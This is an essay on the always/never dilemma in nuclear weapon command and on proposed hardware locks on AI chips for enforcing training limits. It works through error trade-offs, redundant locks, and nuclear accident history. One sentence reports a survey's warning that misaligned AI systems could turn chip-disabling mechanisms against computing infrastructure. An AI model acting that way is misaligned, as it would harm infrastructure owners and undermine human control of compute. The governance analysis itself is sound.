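# The always/never dilemma in nuclear command and in locks on AI chips

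## What is asked of nuclear weapons and of locks on AI chips

The always/never dilemma is a problem in the design and command of nuclear weapons. A government that relies on these weapons for deterrence wants them to work every time it orders their use, even just after a surprise attack, and never to detonate otherwise, even if there is an accident or someone else gets hold of them. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance have proposed locks on the specialised chips companies use to train AI models, so that states could hold each other to agreed limits on training. Such a lock would have to allow some uses and block others, and some of its proponents cite the coded locks on American nuclear weapons as a precedent.

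The *always demand* is that a device work whenever someone with authority has ordered or permitted its use. The *never demand* is that it not work by accident or without authority. A device fails the always demand if it blocks an authorised use, as when a bomb stays inert after a valid presidential order. This is called a *wrongful block*. A device fails the never demand if it allows an unauthorised use, as when a thief sets off a bomb, and this is called a *wrongful release*.

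### What political leaders asked of the weapons

The usual formulation comes from the American political scientist Peter Feaver. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, draws on Feaver's 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians* to say that nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered and never without proper authorisation. Feaver's later wording is a little wider. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter, Feaver and Geers write that political authorities wanted the weapons to be available "even under the most extreme conditions". On that reading, the always demand also requires that the weapon and somebody entitled to give the order survive the attack, and that the order gets through.

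The weapon laboratories use the same pair of words. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, an announcement of a documentary of that name, describes policymakers after the Second World War who wanted assurance that a weapon would work if called upon and never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent. Sandia, which engineered many of the safety and control features of American weapons, adds that a nuclear weapon, unlike most machines, may lie dormant for decades before the president may need it at once.

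Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the military commands "have been asked to do the impossible". Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage, in which Sagan credits Feaver with the phrase and describes the demands of the Cold War. The commands had to be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, whether the United States struck first or had already suffered a catastrophic attack. They also had to do this without ever having a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use. Sagan judged that they had done the job less successfully than people knew at the time, but more successfully than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributed the problems to inherent limits on how safe any organisation can be, and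 expressly not to incompetence.

"Impossible" can mean two things here. The first is that no organisation is perfect, so a government could not fully achieve "always" or "never" even if it cared about only one of them. The second is that steps towards one demand can set back the other, which is what makes the problem a dilemma. Feaver and Geers make the second claim in a limited form. They say that "many" measures for the always side posed risks for the never side, and vice versa, which allows for measures that help one side without harming the other.

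Feaver adds a third demand, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma. Nuclear weapons were to be under the highest level of civilian control, far beyond what the country required for conventional arms. The never demand can be met without meeting this one. If a president authorises a general in advance to fire in stated circumstances (*predelegation*), and the general fires when those circumstances arise, the use is authorised, but no elected official took the decision on the day. The difference matters because officers and politicians may want different things. Feaver and Geers write that officers under attack may feel that they must use their weapons or lose them, while civilian leaders might accept a tactical loss to keep a war from escalating. In a top-secret meeting in June 1958, President Eisenhower drew on the military theorist Clausewitz to argue that war is a political act, so one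 must expect civil authorities to seek control of it. Some measures that strengthened civilian control made the always/never dilemma worse, and Feaver and Geers describe the American system as a running series of compromises among the three aims.

### Reliability, safety, use control and authority

Writers on nuclear command use words like "safety", "security" and "control" loosely, and it is easy to confuse four problems that need different remedies.

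Reliability, in the narrow sense, is the likelihood that a weapon works as designed once the crew has received a valid order and everything needed to carry it out. It is only part of the always demand, since a flawless bomb is useless if the order never arrives. Arceneaux uses the word more broadly, for a whole arsenal, and sets it against the arsenal's safety and security.

Safety deals with accidents, such as an aircraft fire, a dropped bomb or a short circuit, in which nobody involved wants an explosion. Arceneaux defines accidental use as an unintentional launch that results from mishandling, poor design or some other unintended cause.

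*Use control* guards against people who want to use the weapon but have no authority to do so. They can be military commanders as well as terrorists. Arceneaux's cases of unauthorised use include a commander who deliberately goes around the chain of command and one who fires without asking because enemy troops are about to overrun the position. The best-known measure of use control is the *permissive action link* (PAL), a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until somebody enters the right code. Sandia National Laboratories describe it as an engineered barrier against an unauthorised person who has already obtained access to the weapon. A coded lock does not keep a warhead inert in a bomb-bay fire. That takes a separate component, which would not stop a trained crew that has decided to use the weapon. Popular accounts often blur this distinction. For example, *Always/Never*,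 The President and the Bomb's reference entry on the Sandia film, lists PALs together with devices against accidental detonation and calls them all "safety features".

Authority is the entitlement, under law or orders, to decide. It can change without any change to the hardware, as when a president signs a predelegation order. Authority and ability can each exist without the other. In the arrangement that Arceneaux calls delegative control, operators hold complete, usable weapons in peacetime and so have the ability to fire at any time, "even if not the authority". A president whose communications have failed has full authority but no means of exercising it. Feaver and Geers similarly distinguish possession of a weapon from the capacity to use it, and authority in law from authority in fact. The *authoriser* is the person or body that can issue the code that releases a lock, and the *holder*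 is whoever physically has the locked device. Use control is needed because these are often different people.

The term *positive control* is also ambiguous. Specialists often use it for the assurance that forces will act on a valid order (the always demand), and use *negative control* for the assurance that they will not act without one (the never demand). But "positive control" has another established meaning, which concerns the never demand. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American long-range bombers in the Cold War, used it for a procedure in which bombers could take off on warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an explicit order to continue. "Positive" there describes the order that the crew must have, and the aim is to prevent an attack that nobody ordered. American military rules similarly refer to "positive measures" against accidents and unauthorised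 use. Readers can tell only from context which demand a writer means by "positive control".

### Training runs, and why a limit might go into the chip

A current AI model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it by passing data through the network and correcting the weights a little at a time until the output improves. This whole computation is called a *training run*. Sastry, Heim and colleagues call training the most compute-intensive part of AI development in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long survey of how governments might regulate AI through its hardware. The amount of computation in a training run depends mainly on how many weights the model has and how much data it processes. It is usually measured in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip.

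A large training run needs many chips. A good AI chip of the early 2020s sustained about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so it would need roughly 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or 8,000 years, to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand such chips would finish in about a month if they shared the work perfectly. The chips must also exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers normally put them in large data centres with very fast connections. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article of October 2026, estimates that any model well beyond the current frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Campaigners for a pause wrote the article and have an interest in showing that nobody could hide such a run, but their estimate is of the same order of magnitude as this calculation.

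*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit AI training runs to set numbers of FLOP. The parties would not trust each other, so the plan relies heavily on tracking chips and checking what they do. Chips are easier to monitor than data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone can copy, because they are physical objects from a supply chain with very few producers.

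Someone who detects a violation by monitoring chips still has to stop it, which is why chip locks are attractive. A *chip lock* is any mechanism in an AI chip or its firmware that stops or limits computation unless set conditions are met. Sastry and colleagues point out that a hardware restriction stays with the chip wherever it goes and whoever owns it, and that it prevents forbidden uses, whereas a law would only punish them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, adds that powerful chips are often placed, for financial and strategic reasons, in locations with little oversight, where theft and unauthorised use are hard to prevent by guarding the building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes on-chip security systems that could verify or enforce claims about how a chip is used without revealing the user's secrets. A state might accept such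 systems more readily than foreign inspectors in its data centres.

The same two demands apply to an AI chip with a lock. The chip must always run every computation the authoriser has permitted, for as long as the permission lasts, and must never contribute to a training run the authoriser has not permitted, no matter who holds the chip.

Both requirements already appear in the design literature, though sources differ in how strict they are. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) makes it essential that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated tampering, unless the attempt permanently ruins the device. Petrie's primary objective is to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, and a further requirement is that nobody be able to exploit the lock to block legitimate use. Petrie's looser version seems more sensible for a limit on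 large training runs. Unlike one working stolen bomb, which is a catastrophe, one unlocked chip would take thousands of years to train a frontier model, by the arithmetic above.

The president has the authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons, but the chip proposals are much vaguer about who would have authority over the locks. Petrie treats this as outside the paper's scope and mentions domestic regulators or the member states of an international agreement as options. Civilian control, the last part of Feaver's trilemma, therefore has no settled counterpart in the chip proposals.

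All of this is still a proposal. According to Sharma's November 2026 column *'Kill switch'*, chips on the general commercial market usually have no kill switch, and there is no widely documented case of a chipmaker acknowledging that it remotely disabled chips over an export-control violation. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two advocates of a "hardwired pause", reported that the American and Chinese governments have so far declined to slow AI by regulation. The advocates' plan would replace today's chips with ones that run existing models well but are of no practical use for training new models. No one's permission could make such chips useful for training, so for training the plan gives up the always demand.

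### Where the comparison with permissive action links comes from

Sastry and colleagues compare locks on AI chips with those on nuclear weapons when they discuss "multiparty control" of risky training runs. They imagine a "start switch" for large amounts of computing power, with chips beginning a job only after all the parties involved had approved it cryptographically. Those parties might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They concede that this would be drastic but point to precedent in other high-risk technologies, writing that "nuclear weapons use similar mechanisms, called permissive action links" (PALs). They describe PALs as requiring multiple authorised people to unlock a weapon for possible use, and say that involving several parties reduces the risk of error or malice and increases accountability.

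Sastry and colleagues liken chip locks to permissive action links (PALs) only in the number of people who must agree, and this describes PALs somewhat inaccurately. A PAL checks a code. The requirement that two people act together comes largely from separate rules on crews and custody, though an authoriser can also split a code between two people. Sastry and colleagues do not argue that chip locks would work as well as PALs have, or consider how much PALs reduce readiness. They call the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, and they say that the feasibility and robustness of hardware enforcement in general are unproven. They also disagree among themselves about which of the mechanisms in their survey, if any, would be desirable.

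The survey recognises the danger of a wrongful block, though not by that name, when it notes that any party with a veto could hold up technical advances that most people would want. Its neighbouring passage on remote enforcement warns that malicious actors, or even misaligned AI systems, could turn a disabling mechanism against computing infrastructure, causing heavy financial losses and in some scenarios putting human safety at risk. The survey does not connect these worries to the nuclear side of its comparison, where the same worry has a long history. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) later cited the survey and took up multiparty control in much the same form, with the chips for a frontier run starting only once all parties had approved the workload.

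This literature also makes other kinds of nuclear comparisons. An appendix to the same survey compares AI training to uranium enrichment because both depend on an input that is hard to make and that regulators can count and track. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, finds that, with certain preparations, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty through hardware would be ones that states managed in nuclear arms control. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a similar point in a January 2024 article on the CNAS website, using the example of the seismometer network that detects underground nuclear tests.

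These comparisons support the idea that states can catch each other cheating. They have little bearing on the always demand, because a seismometer's false alarm may start a quarrel but does not switch anything off, whereas a lock's false alarm stops work that the agreement allows. The comparison with PALs does raise the always/never question for chips, but it also fits least well, because the American government put PALs on weapons under its own command arrangements, while a treaty lock would sit in chips that a rival state owns and may want to unlock. Can a chip lock be strict enough to stop that state's forbidden training and still let permitted training run, and how much does the American experience with nuclear weapons help answer that?

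## When the two demands conflict

Either demand is easy to meet alone, but doing well on both is difficult. Let *b* be the probability of a wrongful block each time someone attempts an authorised use, and *r* the probability of a wrongful release each time someone attempts an unauthorised one. A lock that never opens stops every unauthorised use but also blocks every authorised one, so b = 1 and r = 0. With no lock, b = 0 and r = 1.

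### What each error costs

Suppose that in a year people attempt A authorised uses and U unauthorised ones, and that a wrongful block costs C_b and a wrongful release C_r. The expected loss for the year is then:

L = (A × b × C_b) + (U × r × C_r)

The number of attempts matters as much as the harm an error does. As Feaver and Geers point out, the American military has prepared for nuclear war ever since Hiroshima and Nagasaki but has never fought one. For a nuclear weapon, A is therefore close to zero and C_b is enormous. A chip that needed fresh permission every day would have A = 365, and at b = 0.01 it would wrongly stop three or four times a year. The formula simplifies by treating A and U as fixed. An enemy who learns that a country's weapons often fail may be more willing to attack, and thieves try more often where they expect to succeed.

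Designers can usually trade b against r by changing a setting. A lock that disables the device after three wrong codes may shut out a flustered crew, while one that allows a thousand tries gives a thief a better chance of guessing the code. A single setting rarely avoids both errors. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, explains why in a report on algorithms that rate air passengers as dangerous or harmless. However accurate the algorithm is, the scores of the two groups overlap, so choosing a threshold involves a trade-off. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan distinguish two ways to improve such yes/no decisions. Making the test more accurate can reduce both errors, while choosing the threshold according to how harmful each error is reduces one but increases the other.

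In an invented example, a designer can choose any setting for which b × r = 0.0001. If A × C_b equals U × C_r, the expected loss is lowest at b = r = 0.01. If the loss from each wrongful release then becomes 100 times as large, the best setting is b = 0.1 and r = 0.001. The owner should accept ten times as many wrongful blocks to get a tenth as many wrongful releases, which makes the expected loss about 80 per cent lower than it would be at the old setting.

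Doctors choose cutoffs for diagnostic tests in the same way. Analyse-it's *Decision threshold*, a page in the manual of a statistics program, gives a formula that weighs false alarms against missed cases by the ratio of the harm each does. The formula has no term for how common the disease is, which amounts to assuming that A and U are equal. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975), in a primer on medical decision making, say the right cutoff also depends on whether the physician is concerned with harm to health, financial cost or the information the test provides. With locks, the two errors may also harm different people. A company bears most of the loss when a chip lock wrongly stops its training run, while other states bear much of the loss from a wrongful release, so the company and those states would want different settings even if they agreed about every probability.

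Nuclear-armed states make this choice in a coarser way. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux contrasts a state that keeps its weapons fully assembled because it fears a first strike on its leaders with one that keeps them in parts because it fears its own commanders. Assembled weapons are ready sooner but have fewer barriers against an accident or a rogue officer. Arceneaux argues that every state must hand over the ability to fire at some point if it wants to fire at all, so what matters is whether it does this in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. In terms of the formula, a government can keep a strict setting while an authorised use is unlikely and relax it as A rises. But it then has to make the change when its command system is under the most strain.

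Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that American priorities should have shifted since the Cold War. Davis, a former senior official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, would assume that the response to a surprise nuclear attack could reasonably wait many hours, and would therefore rule out predelegation and launch under attack (firing before the enemy's warheads land), except as options during a high alert. If delay does less harm than it used to, C_b has fallen and the best setting is stricter.

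### Combining locks

With one lock, the designer can lower r only by raising b. Combining several locks can improve this tradeoff. We consider identical locks with b = r = 0.01 and assume for now that their errors are independent.

If two locks must both open, an unauthorised user has to get past both, so r = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. An authorised user also needs both to open, which happens with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so b = 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. If either lock is enough, the numbers swap, giving b = 0.0001 and r = 0.0199. In both arrangements b + r is 0.02, the same as for a single lock. A second lock of this sort is therefore only worth having if one error matters more than the other.

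Now suppose the device works if any two of three locks open. An authorised user is locked out only if at least two locks wrongly stay shut, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The same calculation gives r ≈ 0.0003. Both errors have fallen by a factor of more than 30, so better design can reduce both at once.

Two locks that must both open have a third of the r that voting has, and a lower expected loss once wrongful releases weigh more than 99 times as much as wrongful blocks (U × C_r > 99 × A × C_b). Adding more locks that must all open eventually increases the expected loss. If wrongful releases weigh 1,000 times as much, three locks are better than two, but a fourth increases the loss because by then nearly all of it comes from wrongful blocks. Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) credit Barlow, Hunter and Proschan with working out the optimum number of redundant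 units for systems whose parts can fail in two ways.

Engineers use the same arithmetic for systems that shut down an industrial plant when something goes wrong. A failure to shut down when necessary corresponds to a wrongful release, and an unnecessary shutdown corresponds to a wrongful block. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide from the consultancy Kenexis, starts with a single sensor that fails to trigger a necessary shutdown 3.3 per cent of the time. If either of two sensors can trigger the shutdown, the failure rate falls to 0.14 per cent, but unnecessary shutdowns double. If both must agree, the failure rate rises to 6.6 per cent, but unnecessary shutdowns are more than a thousand times rarer than with one sensor. If any two of three must agree, the failure rate is 0.43 per cent and unnecessary shutdowns are about 500 times rarer than with one. Kenexis nevertheless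 recommends a single device wherever one is good enough, because it is the cheapest and the easiest to maintain.

Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that in theory enough relays (electrically operated switches), properly arranged, can make a circuit as reliable as anyone likes, however unreliable the relays are. But Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, pointed out that a majority vote would itself depend on unreliable parts. One scheme by the mathematician John von Neumann could cut the error rate of a vote-counting component from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10^20, but only with a redundancy of 60,000 to 1. In the three-lock example, a vote counter that erred once in a thousand times would raise b and r from about 0.0003 to about 0.0013.

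### Locks that fail together

Real locks do not fail independently. If a crew reads the codes for all three locks from one misprinted sheet, all three will reject a valid order. If all three have the same design, an intruder who finds a flaw in one can open the others.

Reliability engineers often describe this with a *beta factor* (β), the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with other components. Suppose β is 10 per cent for both errors. Each lock's error rate of 0.01 then splits into a shared part of 0.001 and an independent part of 0.009.

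| Arrangement | b, all errors independent | r, all errors independent | b, 10% shared | r, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lock | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Two locks, both must open | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 0.0189 | 0.0011 |
| Two locks, either is enough | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.0011 | 0.0189 |
| Three locks, any two must open | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

The shared cause raises an error most where redundancy had reduced it most. With two locks that must both open, r is eleven times higher than it was without the shared cause, while b is slightly lower. exida, which sells industrial safety services, notes the same pattern in shutdown systems. No number of extra locks of the same design can bring either error below 0.001.

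A beta factor of 10 per cent may even be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's 2013 handbook, and conclude that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. Their data vary a lot, and some installations had no shared failures for certain equipment.

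These figures also apply only to equipment that nobody is trying to defeat. Someone who wants to use a stolen weapon or a locked chip will look for a flaw that all the locks share. The r that engineers measure in tests might be tiny until somebody finds that flaw, and then rise close to 1 for every lock of that design.

Human backups have similar problems. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might reduce security through common-mode error (one fault defeats all the guards), social shirking (each guard leaves the work to the others) and overcompensation (people take more risks because they trust the backup). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the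 three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that such effects exist but replies that they show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

The table supports Bunn here, at least for faults that nobody is looking for. Even when a tenth of the errors are shared, voting makes both kinds of error about eight times rarer than they are with a single lock. Davis likewise wants American nuclear command to put less weight on cost-effectiveness and more on redundancy and avoiding common-mode failures.

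### Four conditions for a dilemma

The arithmetic shows that the two demands do not always conflict. Writers on nuclear command mostly assume the conflict, because nuclear weapons are their only case. The test below does not come from their work. It is an attempt to state what must be true of any locked device for the always/never dilemma to apply.

1. Permitted and forbidden uses pass through the same component.
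2. The device can mistake one for the other.
3. The authoriser may be unreachable or may refuse.
4. Nobody can repair either error in time.

If condition 1 and either condition 2 or condition 3 hold, then for a given quality of design, measures that reduce one error tend to increase the other. This trade-off is a dilemma if condition 4 also holds. All four conditions are matters of degree.

Condition 1 matters because without it, a designer can handle the two demands separately. A museum that displays a replica and keeps the original in a safe can make the safe as hard to open as it likes, because visitors don't need access to the original.

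Condition 2 holds for almost any lock, because a lock can only check a stand-in for authority, such as a code. It cannot distinguish a thief with a stolen code from an officer with a valid order. Making the code longer protects against guessing but not against theft.

Under condition 3, even a lock that never confuses anyone can block a use that it should allow, because permission does not arrive. The usual remedies give more people the means of release, which raises r. Feaver and Geers show this for predelegation. A commander who is to fire after losing all contact with political leaders must already have everything needed to issue a legitimate launch order, so no coded lock can block that order. Such a commander could also make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command. Feaver and Geers conclude that predelegation favours "always" at the expense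 of "never" and of civilian control.

An authoriser's refusal counts as a wrongful block only if the authoriser owes the permission. If a president declines to order a strike, a weapon that stays inert is working properly. But if a treaty entitles a company to train a model and the body that runs the locks withholds the licence (the signed permission that lets a locked chip run), that body has wrongfully blocked the company.

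Condition 4 is about the costs in the formula. If people can quickly correct one of the errors, its cost is low, and the designer can accept more of that error to reduce the other. When neither can be corrected, the designer has no safe error to accept. A crew whose bomb fails to arm during a war may have no time to fix it, and nobody can undo a detonation.

People also have to notice an error before they can repair it. Kenexis calls an unnecessary shutdown an "overt" failure, because everyone notices when the plant stops. A sensor that has stopped working is a "covert" failure, which stays hidden until the plant needs the sensor. In a plant that runs all the time, only one of the two errors is hidden. In a stored bomb, both can stay hidden for years, because a lock that would wrongly stay shut looks the same as one that would wrongly open unless somebody tests it.

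### A fire door and a bank vault

A shop's emergency exit has a bar that anyone can push and an alarm that sounds when the door opens. The permitted use is escaping a fire, and the forbidden use is leaving with unpaid goods. Both go through the same door, and the bar works the same way for a customer and a thief, so conditions 1 and 2 hold and there is a trade-off. Condition 3 does not apply, because nobody has to give permission.

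The shop has no dilemma, because condition 4 fails. Nobody can bring back a customer who died behind a locked door, but the shop can recover or replace stolen goods. So it can set b as close to zero as possible and accept that r is practically 1. The alarm reduces the loss from a wrongful release by bringing a guard sooner, though it does not physically stop a thief.

The alarm can fail by staying silent or by sounding for no reason. All About Circuits, a website that teaches electronics, describes a simple circuit in which closing any of several switches sounds a siren. It warns that breaks are the more likely wiring fault, and in this design a break keeps the siren silent. Kenexis describes the opposite design for industrial plants, in which current flows all the time and losing it triggers the shutdown. The designer cannot prevent every broken wire but can choose which error a broken wire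 causes. The designer of a chip lock faces the same choice about what happens when the lock loses contact with its authoriser.

A time lock keeps a bank vault shut until a set hour, even if the manager enters the right combination. It is meant to make threatening the manager at night useless to robbers. The manager and the robbers need the same door, and a combination entered under threat is identical to one entered freely. No authoriser can release the lock until morning. Conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold, more fully than for the fire door.

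Even so, banks can reasonably use such locks, because a manager who needs cash at midnight can wait until morning with little harm, while a robbery may cost the bank a lot of money. The sensible setting is the reverse of the fire door's, with r as low as possible and b equal to 1 for most of the night. If an employee were trapped inside, however, waiting until morning could be fatal. The bank could deal with that by adding a ventilation hole too narrow for a thief. Air and money would then no longer depend on the same opening, so condition 1 would fail for the air supply, which cannot wait.

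A nuclear weapon that a government relies on for retaliation meets all four conditions. An authorised crew and a rogue one would use the same firing system, and a lock can check codes but not intentions. The president may be dead or out of contact, and there would be no time to correct either a failure to fire when ordered or an unauthorised use.

### Feaver and Geers on cyber weapons

Feaver and Geers have already considered whether the dilemma applies to a newer technology, cyber weapons. In 2017 they asked whether military commanders should have advance authority to use these weapons, as some once had for nuclear weapons. They noted that both kinds of attack can be fast and unexpected, and that both involve technology few political leaders understand. But they judged that for the foreseeable future the always/never dilemma would not apply to cyber weapons "quite like it applies in the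 nuclear domain". They end the chapter with a stronger claim, that cyber attacks do not pose the dilemma at all because they pose no apocalyptic threat to the United States, "at least not yet".

Most of their reasons concern the consequences. The effects of a cyber attack are often temporary, and victims can sometimes reverse them quickly. An attack usually involves many steps at human speed, so defenders have several chances to stop it. The United States is under some form of cyber attack almost constantly and tolerates the minor ones, whereas nuclear planners were preparing for a single event that never came. These differences are relevant to condition 4. If a commander without cyber weapons can do nothing for a day, the country will probably recover, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of predelegation.

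Their other reason is attribution. A ballistic missile has "a return address", but the victim of a cyber attack often cannot tell who is behind it, so a commander with advance authority might hit the wrong target. Cyber weapons are worse than nuclear ones here, because it is harder to tell a counterattack that political leaders would want from one they would not. This is close to condition 2, except that the person giving the order makes the mistake, not the device. Feaver and Geers still think the dilemma is weaker for cyber weapons, so they seem to give more weight to the ability to recover than to the risk of confusion. They find advance authority easiest to defend for defensive measures such as discarding malicious traffic, which can be done without knowing who sent it.

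Feaver and Geers seem to set the bar too high by making the dilemma depend on an existential threat. They include nuclear-armed air-defence missiles in the same problem, although these would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, and one missile fired without authority would not have ended American society. A better criterion is whether anyone can correct the error in time. Their conclusion about cyber weapons is also provisional, since they say nobody knows how damaging a cyber attack could be. They mention a reported American plan that would have disabled Iran's air defences, its communications and crucial parts of its power grid.

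For chip locks, the useful part of this precedent is its method of asking what happens after each error before adopting a remedy from nuclear command. Condition 1 clearly holds for chips, because the same processors can run both permitted and forbidden training. Condition 4 is much less certain. A chip lock is more like the bank vault than the bomb if a wrongful block delays a developer by a few days while a wrongful release produces a model that anyone can copy, because then only the release is irreversible.

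## Preventing accidental detonation

Early American atomic bombs could hardly cause a nuclear explosion by accident, because their nuclear material was usually kept out of the bomb until shortly before use. It sat in a removable capsule, which the crew inserted, usually in the bomb bay during flight. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, mentions several accidents in which a bomb's ordinary high explosive went off with no capsule inside, so no nuclear explosion could follow.

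In the late 1950s, designers began to seal the nuclear material into the weapon at the factory. Sealed weapons were ready sooner and exposed workers to less radiation. They also made long-range missile warheads practical, since nobody can insert a capsule into a missile in flight. The change helped meet the always demand, but it gave up the simplest way to meet the never demand, which was to keep the nuclear material out of the weapon until it was needed. Now only switches and similar parts prevented a stray electric current from causing a nuclear explosion.

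### Goldsboro and Thule

Many of the new weapons had a "ready/safe" switch, which a small motor turned when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. Weaver points out in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that a loose or shorted wire could supply the same 28 volts, and that a crew member could bump the control. Other safeguards were sensors that responded only to a certain acceleration or air pressure. But a bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

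On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb fell free and broke up on impact. The other deployed its parachute and landed with little damage. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo. The second bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. The fourth, a ready/safe switch still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from reaching the explosive. Jones found this alarming, partly because other weapons had flown with their ready/safe switches enabled after a short circuit or a human mistake.

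If four mechanisms must all fail before a bomb can detonate, a detonation should be extremely unlikely, provided the failures are independent. At Goldsboro they were far from independent, because one event defeated three of the mechanisms together.

On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed its four nuclear weapons. There was no nuclear detonation, but the crash scattered radioactive material over the sea ice. The next day, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. Wolfgang treats Thule and a similar crash at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 as the accidents that led to formal safety criteria. An incident in December 1964 had already shown that designers could not just list the accidents they expected. A bomber caught fire on an icy runway in Indiana, and its weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination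 their designers had not anticipated.

### The criteria of 1968

Officials had tried before to set an acceptable risk of accidental detonation. According to Weaver, one Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. Such figures were hard to compare because some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was also often unclear whether a number applied to one weapon or to all of them.

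Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set a common standard in a letter of 14 March 1968. It covers premature detonation caused by malfunctioning components before the weapon receives its "prearm" signal, which must come before final arming and firing. The probability must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal ones. In Wolfgang's summary of the criteria, a detonation counts only if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT.

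Walske also required every weapon to be *one-point safe*, meaning that if its high explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear detonation must be less than one in a million. For a weapon to produce its full nuclear yield, the explosive must go off with precise timing and squeeze the nuclear material evenly. A crash or a fire is more likely to set it off at a single point. A one-point-safe weapon can still scatter plutonium, because the criterion concerns only nuclear yield.

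These limits are strict. If 10,000 weapons each barely met the one-in-a-billion criterion, the chance that any of them would ever detonate in normal conditions would be one in 100,000. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. If each had involved one weapon that barely met the one-in-a-million criterion, the chance of at least one detonation across the 32 accidents would have been about one in 31,000.

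The letter defines normal conditions as those in which the military expects the weapon to remain fully reliable, and abnormal conditions as those in which it does not. The "always" demand therefore no longer applies to a weapon that has been through a crash or a fire, so designers are free to let such a weapon destroy its own ability to detonate.

Engineers cannot test a weapon directly against these numbers. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a part fails less than once in a million exposures, they would have to expose about 3 million parts without a single failure. Wolfgang gives a lower figure, tens or hundreds of thousands, but that is still far more than the laboratories would build. The accident record also helps little, because 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation show only, at the same level of confidence, that the probability of a nuclear detonation in an accident is below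 about 9 per cent. In several of those accidents, the capsule was not in the bomb.

Engineers therefore build several safety subsystems, each of which should fail no more than once in a thousand accidents, and multiply those probabilities to estimate how often all of them would fail together. The result is one in a million for two subsystems and one in a billion for three. About 3,000 trials without a failure would support the one-in-a-thousand claim for a single subsystem. Weaver warns that the multiplication works only if the subsystems fail independently, which becomes harder to ensure as a design gets more complicated. If a tenth of each subsystem's failures came from a shared cause, two of them would fail together about once in 10,000 accidents, a hundred times as often as the criterion allows.

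### How a modern weapon stays safe

In the late 1960s, Sandia set up a group to study how weapon parts behave in fires and crashes. Circuit boards melted and shorted, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. Sandia displayed burned circuit boards at a 1974 briefing, but some military officials thought there was already "enough safety", according to *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014).

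Sandia's new approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, relies on a few parts whose behaviour engineers can predict even in accidents they did not foresee.

A metal barrier surrounds the detonators and the electronics that fire them, and keeps out lightning, static and current from damaged wiring. The space inside the barrier is called the *exclusion region*.

An authorised firing signal still has to get in, so the entrance has a *strong link*, a mechanical switch that stays disconnected until it receives one specific pattern of signals. Designers make it tough enough to stay disconnected in most accidents.

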